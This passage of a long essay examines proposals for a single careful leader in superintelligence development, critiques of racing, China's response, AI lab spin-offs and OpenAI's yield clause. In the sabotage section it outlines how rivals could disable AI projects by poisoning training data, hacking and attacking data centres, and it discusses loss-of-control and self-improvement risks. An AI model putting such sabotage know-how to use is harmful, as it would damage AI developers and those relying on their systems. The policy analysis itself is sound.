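In *IV. The Project*, a later essay in the series, Aschenbrenner expected the leading American labs to merge, more or less voluntarily, into a government-backed project by 2027 or 2028. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. Allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea would join. Other countries, including dictatorships, would get a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that the coalition wouldn't attack them with superintelligence, provided they gave up their own projects. He would offer China a deal only once it was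 clear that the United States would win.

He trusted the government more than start-ups because courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained its power for centuries. He thought the AI labs' special governance arrangements, by contrast, had failed their first test. But he wasn't confident that a government project would handle the safety problems competently. He also called his main claim a prediction, because he thought the government would take over whether or not anyone recommended it.

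Amodei proposed a similar plan, the "entente strategy", that October in *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would seek a clear, even if temporary, advantage in powerful AI by securing its supply chain, expanding quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits with any country that supported its efforts to promote democracy. Its adversaries would become more isolated until they were better off accepting the same bargain. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies kept the advantage they had at the end of the Cold War.

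He preferred this leader because he feared what authoritarian governments would do with powerful AI. His strategy didn't rest on a claim that democracies would be better at controlling the technology. A democracy could be careful about human rights and still build an AI system that it couldn't control.

The third proposal came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress. Its annual report of 19 November 2024 made 32 recommendations, the first of which, according to MeriTalk, was an AGI programme. The commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as quoted in Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*. The commission favoured partnerships between government and industry but gave no specific investment plan.

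The commission's request gives no reason to expect the winner to be careful. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, defended the idea by saying that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. That argument for winning would appeal to a Chinese official as much as to an American one. Altman had also wanted a Manhattan Project in 2015, but he at least said it should hold the technology on the world's behalf. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes seven safety features for a project under the US government's direct control, which suggests how much the commission left out.

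### Why a comfortable lead could invite an attack

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the assumptions of people who want to race to build superintelligence, and argue that those same assumptions imply that racing is extremely dangerous. The first assumption is that superintelligence would give the state that built it a decisive military advantage. That would require an advance too sudden for others to catch up or intervene, and capable of defeating a rival's nuclear deterrent. The second is that governments are rational, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence would mean, because a government that didn't understand this would have no reason to race.

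On these assumptions, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence. They might decide attacking its data centres and chip factories was safer than letting it finish, especially if they thought cyberattacks or conventional weapons would keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to very powerful AI in which the states that fell behind regularly ended in direct military conflict.

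They consider three ways the United States might avoid this. China might not realise what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might hide the project, but it would have trouble concealing the construction, the electricity use and the movements of so many researchers. Or China might hold off because it thought it could win, but then the race would be too close for either side to spare time for safety.

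The two-year lead that would let the United States be careful would also make its project worth attacking, which is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan. China could erase the lead by stealing the models, and if it couldn't steal them, it would have more reason to use force. Aschenbrenner saw some of this danger. He expected "tremendous" incentives to strike first and wanted to offer China a deal partly to avoid a last-ditch attack, but he would make the offer when China had the most to fear.

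Katzke and Futerman add that a successful project could destroy American democracy. The few people in control of a superintelligence would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans that the United States would have over other countries. Aschenbrenner relied on soldiers' ability to refuse illegal orders, but he also warned that a dictator with superintelligence could have a robot army programmed to obey. An American president with such an army wouldn't need human soldiers' consent either.

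Most of these harms would arise only if someone adopted a plan for a national lead and built the project. Katzke and Futerman also point to harm from what the advocates say. They argue that Amodei's phrases "robust military superiority" and "eternal 1991", which names the year the Soviet Union collapsed, give the Chinese and Russian governments clear reason to worry.

One of their examples shows how such language could matter. Suppose the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control of it, and that holding back leaves a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government concerned only with its own survival will build, because 10% is less than 20%. If China sees the same 10% risk of losing control but thinks the United States is only 5% likely to build, it will hold back. If a campaign in Washington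 persuades Chinese leaders that the chance is really 20%, they will build too, even if Congress never funds the project.

### Whether both sides could hold back

Katzke and Futerman think states could avoid the race, because each would prefer mutual restraint to winning. They call this a trust dilemma. The table gives their illustrative payoffs for one of the two states. The 0 and the 2 are swapped here because their printed version, read in the usual way, doesn't fit their argument.

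| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

A state does best by copying its rival. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, then holding back is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is more than 1/9, or about 11%. With these numbers, inspections could be far from perfect and still prevent a race.

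The result depends heavily on the 2 assigned to racing while the other side holds back. If a government thinks winning alone would be worth 9, it needs to be more than 50% confident that its rival will hold back before it does the same. If it thinks winning alone would be worth more than 10, it will race whatever its rival does, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman choose a low number because they think the winner would probably face war, lose control of its AI or lose its democracy. Someone who thinks the United States could win safely and then protect everyone's freedom would choose a much higher number.

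Aschenbrenner objected to restraint on different grounds. He called an international safety treaty "fanciful" because either side could secretly restart its programme, and a few months' lead might be decisive. He argued that arms control worked in the 1980s because the United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of nuclear weapons, so neither could gain much by cheating and building more. He thought an agreement to have none would have been much less stable.

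Katzke and Futerman reply that superintelligence would need enormous data centres, which other countries could see and distinguish from most civilian AI. They admit this might change if developers could spread training over many sites or use much less hardware. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Matthew Rendall and two colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available computers. A treaty based on counting data centres might therefore allow years of safety work without being a permanent solution.

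Daniel Kokotajlo has proposed a deal that relies on mutual transparency rather than on one careful leader. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, his "Plan A" would have the United States and China ban rapid, automated self-improvement by AI, so that superintelligence arrived in about 2040. Developers would publish what they did in their most advanced training centres. Companies in several countries would be allowed to reach similar levels of ability, so that no project built up an overwhelming lead. If the deal broke down, each side could destroy the computing power that the other had added under it.

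### The threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the AI data company Scale AI, also argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a bid for sole leadership would provoke rivals, but they expect sabotage to stop it. They describe the commission's plan as a "Monopoly Strategy".

One argument holds that rivals have reason to stop a state from building superintelligence, whether or not the state could control it. If the state loses control, every country is in danger, and if it keeps control, its rivals are at its mercy. A promise to be careful won't reassure them, because a careful leader is more likely to keep control.

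Hendrycks and colleagues argue that stopping a project would be fairly easy. Spies could find out what to target, insiders could tamper with the training data, and hackers could quietly spoil the results. If that failed, a rival could attack the power plants or the data centres. Burying a data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and push the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. It would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. They conclude that rivals would disable any serious bid for a monopoly before it finished. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

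"Superintelligence Strategy" describes the commission's project as a compound in the American desert, easily visible to satellites and staffed by top researchers, many of them Chinese nationals, with the stated goal of a monopoly on power. The commission's recommendation mentions neither a compound nor a monopoly. The secure site is closer to Aschenbrenner's plan, and he ended his essay on the project with "See you in the desert, friends." The criticism is therefore fairer to him than to the commission. Still, Chinese officials could easily read a call to race as a bid for global control, since three well-connected Americans did.

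Hendrycks and colleagues still want the United States to compete. They recommend making advanced chips at home, keeping chips away from terrorists and small hostile states, and using AI in the armed forces. To keep the threat of sabotage credible and limit the damage, they suggest that states prepare better cyberattacks on AI projects, build data centres far from cities, and accept inspections that show which projects are harmless. The inspections might calm a rival, but a published plan to prepare attacks on its data centres could alarm it as much as a plan for a monopoly.

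Rendall and colleagues doubt that preventive attacks are as likely as this suggests. Governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it. Cyberattacks might not work, and neither the United States nor China seems likely to bomb a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless computing. Rendall and colleagues think the danger would be much greater if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. A government might then risk nuclear war to avoid being left behind, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

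The political scientist James Fearon argues that states could protect their nuclear forces in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. If Fearon is right, being second would be far less dangerous, and states would have weaker reasons to race or to attack the leader. A government that didn't believe him might still act too quickly in a crisis.

Rendall and colleagues' main reply to Aschenbrenner is that his plan needs too many things to go right. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without being attacked, then either persuade China to accept its safety rules or overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. It would also have to want those rules, and they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether a superintelligence would share human goals. Aschenbrenner also wanted a two-year lead, but Amodei estimates that American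 labs are rarely even a year ahead of Chinese models. Max Tegmark, who attacked the entente strategy in *The Hopium Wars*, thought that "the only winners will be machines" in a race between the United States and China.

### How China has responded

Aschenbrenner and his critics agree that China wasn't racing to superintelligence when he wrote. He warned in 2024 of what would happen "if and when" the Chinese leadership woke up to AGI. In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues found that China still didn't appear to be racing, at least in public. They saw much less secrecy and control over technology than in the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence had been constructed and promoted almost entirely by people associated with the United States. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes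 a passage saying that the real race to AGI is mostly among American companies.

The two sides disagree about what would lead China to start an all-out AI effort. Aschenbrenner expected it to follow from dramatic improvements in models and the huge sums companies would earn from them. Rendall and colleagues fear that American talk of a race could trigger it. Neither seems to have produced such an effort by late 2026, although a secret programme would be hard to rule out.

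Much of China's AI effort began before any of the three proposals was published in 2024, so it cannot have begun as a response to them. In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month. Liang Wenfeng, who ran a Chinese hedge fund, founded the AI company DeepSeek in 2023 with AGI as its goal.

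In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, Liang said that DeepSeek's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. Aschenbrenner had published a month earlier, but the embargo had been in force for almost two years. Amodei's strategy includes such restrictions, so a Chinese reaction to them is evidence about the effects of adopting part of his plan, though it is little evidence about the effects of publishing it.

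Events after the proposals are harder to interpret. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites the Bank of China's promise of 1 trillion yuan for AI and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. Both date from early 2025, a few months after the commission's report, but DeepSeek had also just startled investors around the world with a model that rivalled OpenAI's. DeepSeek's success and the chip controls both gave China reasons to invest in its AI companies and guard their secrets.

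Chinese companies have since begun to talk about superintelligence. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, described AGI as a step toward artificial superintelligence, which he called the ultimate goal. Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report on such talk as possible evidence against their own view. But Alibaba sells cloud computing, so it had a commercial reason to tell customers they would soon need much more of it.

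The closest thing to an official objection is the Global Times's complaint about American hegemony, but it responded to Amodei's 2026 call for a slowdown, not to any of the 2024 proposals. His earlier hope for an "eternal 1991," in which democracies keep the upper hand, probably made that call harder to trust.

### What the evidence can answer

Chinese officials almost certainly knew of the commission's recommendation, which was public, concerned their own country and received international press coverage. It is less clear whether any senior leader read Aschenbrenner or Amodei. China would object to American dominance, but not necessarily to one country being ahead, since its own 2017 plan was to take the lead.

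There is too little evidence to say whether the proposals changed anything China did. An answer would require private records like the OpenAI founders' emails, and the Chinese leadership's discussions are secret. Public statements wouldn't settle it, because an official who wanted more money for AI could cite American threats even if they hadn't influenced the decision.

China would have competed in AI without the proposals, since it was already doing so. On the public evidence, it hasn't started a crash programme to build superintelligence even since the proposals were made, and it is unknown whether it would start one without them.

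The effect of this kind of argument is easier to see in the United States. *Against racing to AGI* notes that the government's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls victory imperative. It also notes that AI companies have argued against regulation, including rules on copyrighted material, by warning that regulation would help China. Even there, the influence of the three proposals is hard to isolate. Journalists quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* found that their private conversations with President Biden's senior officials kept coming back to China, and the chip controls were already two years old when the commission reported.

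American policy has also been inconsistent. The Trump administration has loosened the controls several times and let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A Chinese official trying to judge whether the United States is racing could learn more from those decisions and the Action Plan than from an essay by the head of an AI company. Rendall and colleagues still warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story of a race takes hold. That fear has some support in the models but very little in China's public conduct so far.

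## What the cases share and where they differ

China was developing AI before anyone in Washington proposed a national lead, so its programme can't have begun as a response. It is harder to judge whether the private labs did. The table lists answers to the four questions for each entrant, based on the evidence from its own case.

| Entrant | Did the founders know of the proposal? | Did they object to concentration itself? | Did the proposal change what they did? | Would they or others have entered anyway? |
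| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepMind (2010) | Legg yes, Hassabis probably | No. Legg thought one constrained team would fail | Not its direction, but the institute's contacts helped fund it | Probably, though later or smaller |
| OpenAI (2015) | Musk probably, no sign that Altman did | Musk disputed, Altman no | Disputed | Others probably. OpenAI itself needed Musk |
| Anthropic (2021) | Yes | No. They distrusted Altman | Yes, in the company's design | Others yes |
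| xAI (2023) | Yes | Disputed | Only indirectly | Probably |
| Safe Superintelligence (2024) | Yes | Not as a reason for founding it | Yes, in its secrecy and lack of products | Others yes |
| China's national effort | Almost certainly | Only to American dominance | Unknown | Yes, it had already begun |

Nearly everyone knew of some version of the proposal, so we can infer little from that about why they acted. The labs are also not independent tests, because Musk, Sutskever and Amodei were each involved in more than one of them. Most of the entries in the table involve a few dozen people who knew one another.

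### Objecting to the leader or to having one

Legg wanted to fund several teams, but the table says "no" for DeepMind because his objection to a single team was practical.

The entries for Musk are harder to settle. His 2016 complaint about DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy" is an objection to concentration, and his co-founders' 2017 email shows that he feared Hassabis becoming a dictator. But he also tried to buy DeepMind and to control OpenAI. *Book review* finds his old warnings about AI in the hands of a big corporation strange to read now that his own AI company is part of a trillion-dollar conglomerate, and raises the possibility that the worry was specific to Google. Most likely, Musk sincerely feared any one person other than himself controlling AGI.

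The proposal probably did not change what Musk did. He was already trying to keep DeepMind away from Larry Page in 2013, so he would probably have funded a competitor to Google even if Hassabis had never hoped for a single lab. The entry for xAI is marked "only indirectly" because Musk might not have needed a new company if his co-founders had let him control OpenAI, which they refused to do because they feared concentration.

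Sutskever and Brockman made the clearest objection to concentration in these cases when they told their largest donor that nobody should have absolute control of AGI. They considered leaving but stayed, and their objection didn't lead to a new lab.

Distrust of a particular leader is much more common. Altman wanted "someone other than Google" to build AGI first, Anthropic's founders distrusted Altman, and Musk distrusted almost everyone ahead of him. Sutskever had also lost confidence in Altman, though he didn't give that as his reason for starting SSI. DeepMind's founders showed neither attitude. China's government has good reason to distrust an American leader, but its AI programme is older than the proposals.

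The founders of rival labs usually agreed that it mattered a great deal who led AI development, and decided that they should lead it themselves. At most, Musk's part in OpenAI fits the simplest version of the critics' story, in which someone proposes a single leader and people who object to concentrated power start rival labs to prevent it. The argument for a careful leader can also backfire when it persuades founders that they should be that leader, but founders in other industries have broken with their employers and started rivals without any such argument.

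### Why employees start rival firms

*Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs* (Klepper and Thompson, 2009) reports that in many innovative industries, more than a fifth of new firms are spin-offs founded by employees of existing firms. These spin-offs consistently do better than other start-ups.

Economists had offered three explanations for spin-offs. An employee might hide a valuable discovery because the employer couldn't credibly promise to pay for it. The employer might know about the discovery but neglect it because it would undercut existing products or lay outside the firm's expertise. Or employees of a successful firm might learn the business and then set up on their own. Klepper and Thompson thought all three missed a recurring pattern in the histories of leading spin-offs, in which senior people disagreed about technology or management and those who lost the argument left.

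Eight of the nine leading car spin-offs they examined began this way. Ransom Olds had given up control of Olds Motor Works to a financier, Samuel Smith, to pay for his move into cars. He clashed with Smith and Smith's son over whether to build larger cars and how to reduce defects, lost his position in 1904 and founded Reo. Two years later his former head of sales and former chief engineer left too, after the Smiths withdrew their support for a four-cylinder car at the last minute. In semiconductors, eight employees left Shockley's company in 1957 and founded Fairchild, which itself produced 24 spin-offs, including Intel.

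Klepper and Thompson's model turns this into a rule for when someone leaves. A firm chooses a strategy, x, without knowing the best one, θ. Its value is A − (x − θ)², so it loses the square of its error. Each manager estimates θ from private evidence, and the firm adopts an average of these estimates, weighted by each manager's influence. A manager who thinks the firm's strategy is wrong by Δ expects it to lose Δ² in value, and leaves once that loss reaches k, the cost of starting a new firm.

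Suppose one manager thinks the best strategy is 10, all the others think it is 5, and the firm chooses an average weighted by influence. The dissenter's loss is the square of the gap between 10 and the firm's choice. If the dissenter has a fifth of the influence, the firm chooses 6 and the loss is 16. With half the influence, the firm chooses 7.5 and the loss is 6.25. If starting a new firm costs 9, the dissenter leaves in the first case and stays in the second.

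Managers in the model disagree because one of them is better informed and the others can't tell. If they knew how good one another's evidence was, they would come to agree. At first nobody has much evidence to disagree about, and after many years everyone has learned roughly the right answer, so spin-offs should become more common as a firm ages and then less common. In cars, lasers, semiconductors and law firms, the spin-off rate rose until firms were about 14 years old. The model also predicts more spin-offs when a takeover or a new chief executive reduces a manager's influence, which matches most of the industry studies.

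Anthropic fits this well. Amodei ran much of OpenAI's research but didn't control its releases. OpenAI was then five years old and one of the leading labs, and in most industries better firms produce more spin-offs. SSI also fits, since Sutskever left six months after trying and failing to remove Altman.

The theory fits xAI less well, because Musk had left OpenAI five years before he founded it. His case looks more like that of William Durant, who lost control of General Motors twice and founded a rival car company each time. OpenAI wasn't a spin-off from DeepMind, since neither Altman nor Musk had worked there.

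Thompson and Chen point out in *Disagreements, Employee spinoffs and the Choice of Technology* that many spin-offs began because their founders wanted to continue with old ideas that the parent firm was abandoning. SSI is a research lab with nothing to sell, which makes it more like the early OpenAI than OpenAI is now.

The theory may flatter people who leave, because it assumes that they know better than the colleagues who overruled them. Some of its evidence comes from the founders themselves, whose testimony deserves the same caution as Musk's or Amodei's. Klepper and Thompson are also sure that spin-offs have no single motive. They deliberately leave out competition between the new firm and its parent, which is the main concern for anyone worried about a race. They suggest that spin-offs benefit society because good ideas survive when a firm rejects them, but a second firm with its own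 ideas is more welcome in the laser industry than in one whose technology might kill everyone.

If AI labs split for the same reasons as car makers, the careful-leader proposal explains less of the splitting than its critics think, though it could still have made splits more likely. Someone who believes that the leading lab's choices may decide humanity's future will see a given disagreement as a much bigger loss. In the model, quadrupling the stakes halves the disagreement needed to make a manager leave. But warnings about superintelligence raise the stakes in the same way, so this effect doesn't depend on anyone proposing a single leader.

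### Talent, money and proof

In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left after 27 years to start Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, who had also worked at Google. Jacobs and Dean announced that its mission was to automate machine learning, science and engineering to speed up discovery. By December it had raised $1.2 billion and grown to 43 people. Dean (2026) writes in *Our Seed Round* that thousands of people applied within 24 hours of the launch, and that the founders held more than 400 interviews before they had an office.

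Dean's stated reasons had little to do with who should lead AI development, though Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reports that he told the New York Times that working outside a public company would leave room for decisions that weren't purely in the company's financial interest. Mint's *AI Startup Discovery Loop, founded by former Google Chief Scientist Jeff Dean* also quotes Discovery Loop's careers page, which promises AI that will be an "empowering force for humanity". So the founders have a social aim, but they don't seem to have been rebelling against Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, invested in Discovery Loop and supplies its computing power.

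People who fear a hard takeoff have at least as much reason to worry about Discovery Loop as about a lab founded in protest. The company plans to use its automated research system first to improve its own AI, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion* reports that by December the company had run more than 5,000 automated loops in which AI agents tried to improve its models and infrastructure.

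Other recent founders have left over a purely scientific disagreement. Yann LeCun quit Meta in late 2025 because he thought that it and other leading companies were headed for a dead end with large language models, which he says can't plan ahead. His departure closely fits Klepper and Thompson's theory. DT Next's *Meta’s former AI chief’s startup valued at $3.5 bn* reports that his new company raised more than $1 billion when it was a month old and had 12 employees. Anthropic has produced a spin-off of its own. The Decoder's *Ex-Anthropic researchers launch AI startup Mirendil to tackle scientific research* describes two researchers who left in December 2025 to apply AI to fields such as biology and materials science.

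Investors have made leaving much easier. Ben Spector, a 25-year-old doctoral student, approached them with no product idea and no near-term plan to make money, and his lab, Flapping Airplanes, raised $180 million. Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors* reports that investors are looking for the next OpenAI. Singh cites The Economist's finding that fewer than 35% of the 29 new labs it counted had released a commercial product. In Klepper and Thompson's terms, easy funding lowers k, so a smaller disagreement is enough to start a new lab.

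The earlier labs also proved that a new team could reach the frontier. Radical Ventures, which co-led Discovery Loop's funding, argues that the success of companies such as Anthropic should settle the usual doubts about this. The firm has an obvious interest in saying so, but other investors seem to agree. If the careful-leader proposal helped to create OpenAI or shape Anthropic, it may have contributed indirectly to labs whose founders never considered it. The answers to the four questions wouldn't show that influence.

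Some people need little encouragement to work on AI. When Nick Bostrom asked Geoffrey Hinton why he was doing AI research if he expected governments to use it to terrorise people, Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

At least one of the new founders does discuss safety. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune says he works at Recursive, a start-up building self-improving AI, because he believes someone will inevitably build it and he can do the most good by helping to make it safe. Altman made much the same argument to Musk in 2015.

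Talent, money and proof explain most of the new labs of the 2020s. They explain the founding of DeepMind in 2010 and OpenAI in 2015 less well. DeepMind struggled to find early investors, and Peter Thiel backed it partly because so few others would. OpenAI's founders had no working language model, and they depended on one billionaire who was frightened of AI. Google and Facebook were already competing for researchers by 2013, but few people would have funded an independent AGI lab in the hope of profit. If the careful-leader proposal ever determined whether a lab was founded, it probably did so in those years.

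### EleutherAI and Zuckerberg's letter

One reaction to concentration in practice came from a group of volunteers who wanted to copy GPT-3. OpenAI described the model in a 2020 paper but sold access to it instead of releasing it. That July, the volunteers met on the chat service Discord and set out to build a public version. They called themselves LibreAI, then EleutherAI, after the Greek word for liberty.

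Their accounts of why they did it vary with the audience. Stella Biderman, the group's executive director, told a US Senate forum that the founders felt OpenAI's decision had stifled innovation and research. In *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, she also asked the senators for more public funding of open research. In a light-hearted history published on its first anniversary, EleutherAI gave safety research as a primary motive but also recalled that the founders were stuck in a pandemic and "didn't exactly have anything better to do". The history includes a January 2021 message in which Biderman told members that CoreWeave, which was lending them processors, was excited about "breaking Microsoft's monopoly". So opposition to concentration was part of the project early on, at least for a sponsor.

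The volunteers defended releasing their models by arguing that secrecy had already failed. In a separate post, EleutherAI argued that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper, because "the only secret was that it was possible". The post cites OpenAI's own estimate that it was at best about six months ahead of anyone copying it. But the volunteers wrote that they would not release a model of truly unprecedented size, because nobody could know what it might do.

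If EleutherAI did any harm, it came from a policy of restricted access that OpenAI had actually adopted when it withheld its model. A careful leader that keeps its best systems to itself should expect people to try to copy them. The copies didn't threaten OpenAI's lead much, though. *EleutherAI* (2022) lists the group's largest language model at 20 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), while GPT-3 had 175 billion.

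Mark Zuckerberg objected to concentration more openly than almost any other founder in the table. In Meta's letter *Personal Superintelligence*, dated 30 July 2025, he promised to bring superintelligence to everyone and contrasted this with the view of others in the industry that it "should be directed centrally" to automate all valuable work. In 2016 he had doubted that machines would ever get out of hand, but in the letter he wrote that superintelligence was in sight.

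Zuckerberg's letter is weak evidence that anyone's proposal brought Meta into the field, because the company had run an AI lab since 2013 and had already begun spending heavily on researchers. Liz Hoffman (2025), in *Zuckerberg's new manifesto reveals Meta's shape-shifting strategy*, treats the letter as the vision behind that spending and notes that Zuckerberg has written manifestos at several points of crisis. OpenAI's 2015 announcement also combined a promise to spread AI widely with a search for staff.

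Zuckerberg also objected to central control over what superintelligence is used for, which is different from objecting to one company building it. In his plan, people would direct their own superintelligence, but Meta would supply it. He added that Meta would have to be careful about what it made open source.

### Proposals that left no trace

A historian of rival labs will find the people a proposal provoked but miss those it discouraged. Suppose 100 people could each start an AI lab, and ten of them would do so if nobody said anything. Someone then argues in public for a single careful leader. Three of the ten decide to stay out, and one of the other 90 starts a lab in protest. That leaves eight labs instead of ten, so the proposal has worked. But a historian who studied those eight would find the one founder who was protesting and no sign of the three people who stayed out.

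If a careful-leader argument ever persuaded someone to join a leading lab instead of founding a rival, it probably left no public evidence, because that person would look like any other new employee. John Jumper, a Nobel laureate, left Google for Anthropic in 2026, and Noam Shazeer left for OpenAI. Each could probably have raised money for his own lab, as David Silver did after leaving DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion (Fortune, 2026). Jumper and Shazeer may have had reasons unrelated to safety.

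People sometimes hold back when asked. The year before he co-founded EleutherAI, Connor Leahy made a copy of GPT-2, and people from MIRI persuaded him not to release it because of the precedent it would set. They were arguing for caution about publication, not for a single leader, and the effect didn't last, since he was soon helping to copy GPT-3. The episode is known only because he explained it afterwards.

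The proposals people remember also tend to be the ones that caused an argument. Legg's 2009 funding scheme doesn't seem to have provoked anyone, and it is known today largely because a LessWrong user shared his old blog post.

The missing evidence could also make proposals look better than they were, because few founders who resent another lab's ambitions have to hand over their emails, as OpenAI's founders had to.

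Klepper and Thompson could partly avoid this problem because the statistical studies they drew on also covered firms that produced no spin-offs. A similar study of AI would start with the proposals instead of the labs, listing everyone who argued for a single careful developer, including those who were ignored. It would then compare their listeners' actions with those of similar people who never heard the argument. Nobody has made such a list, and the comparison might be inconclusive because there are so few proposals and many of them reached the same people.

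## Ways of proposing concentration and their costs

Without such a study, anyone who thinks concentration would be safer has to decide what to say based on a few cases. Founders objected to particular leaders more often than to having a single leader, so listeners are likely to care whom a proposal puts in charge and whether the proposer gives anything up.

| Proposal | Who would lead | What the speaker gives up |
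| --- | --- | --- |
| The Singularity Institute's plan | The institute | Nothing |
| Hassabis's single laboratory | DeepMind | Nothing |
| The US commission's AGI programme | The United States | Nothing |
| OpenAI's 2018 charter | Whichever careful project gets close first | Its place in the race, if it judges that another project qualifies |
| Amodei's November 2026 plan | No particular company, but democracies ahead of authoritarian states | Some speed, and the final say over training and releases |
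| Statement on Superintelligence (2025) | Nobody | Little, since few signatories run AI labs |

### A promise to yield

OpenAI's charter is a generous version of the careful-leader proposal, because it allows the leader to be a rival. OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful project with suitable values that came close to AGI first, because it feared "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Such a project would typically have a better-than-even chance of success within two years, and OpenAI said it would work out the details case by case.

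Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that such a promise would considerably reduce the risk of disaster if a lab kept it. With five teams that know one another's capabilities, and μ and e both at 1, the risk is 83%. If the runner-up drops out, the winner only has to stay ahead of the third team, so its average lead doubles from a sixth to a third and the risk falls to 67%, before counting any help from the runner-up's staff.

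OpenAI kept for itself the decision about when to stop competing, and the clause in its charter works best when one project is clearly ahead. The leading American labs are now so close together that OpenAI could nearly always say it was about to catch up. OpenAI also said in the charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to be effective, and a lab that believes this will find it hard to recognise when to stop.

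Distrust also makes yielding harder, because a team that thinks a rival's success would be a disaster has no reason to yield to it. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's closest competitors, is run by people who left OpenAI because they distrusted Altman. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei wrote in June 2026 that powerful AI could arrive within one to two years. If he is right, several labs may already meet the two-year condition, and they are still competing.

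It is unclear whether the promise still holds. Altman published new principles for OpenAI in April 2026, and Euronews (2026) pointed out that they no longer included stepping aside. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote instead that OpenAI expected periods when it would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This commitment is much weaker, since two labs can collaborate for a while and then go back to racing. Altman also promised to be transparent about when and why OpenAI's principles changed, but didn't explain why the clause was left out. In June 2026, the charter on OpenAI's website still contained the clause.

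Altman may have had a principled reason to drop it. Euronews quotes him comparing AGI to a "ring of power" and saying that the only solution was "for no one to have the ring". Someone who believes that has little reason to help another lab, however careful, build AGI first.

OpenAI came closest to yielding in November 2023, after its board removed Altman. In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever testified that there was a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, though he didn't know whether Helen Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. He was very unhappy about the idea, but said the other directors were much more supportive. He said it went no further because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. He also recalled executives warning the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and Toner answering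 that the company's destruction would be consistent with its mission.

Toner's answer had some basis in the charter, where OpenAI said it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe AGI. But the merger differed from the handover the charter described, because the board needed new leaders after a dispute about Altman's honesty and nobody had shown that Anthropic was within two years of AGI. Sutskever was recalling a chaotic few days from two years earlier, so the details may be wrong.

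Removing Altman nearly created another competitor. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any staff who wanted to join them, and most of OpenAI's employees threatened to go. A board can agree to hand over a company's models and money, but the researchers can leave, and may start a rival lab elsewhere if they dislike the new leader.

### Limits that also bind the speaker

Anthropic's chief executive has offered to give up some speed and control without giving up the lead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a US law with five parts:

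- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access.
- Companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
- The government could block models that passed certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

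Amodei denied that Anthropic's strategy meant "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI", but admitted that the company has more influence over others when it is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He also wrote that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he backed three bills to tighten export controls. So he wants American rivals to accept the same limits as Anthropic, while keeping China behind.

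Anthropic had begun to follow parts of the plan before any law required it. It postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage of building a model. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and agreed to try a 14-day version of the waiting period. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei called the voluntary measures experiments, not permanent commitments. Smaller research projects continued during the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

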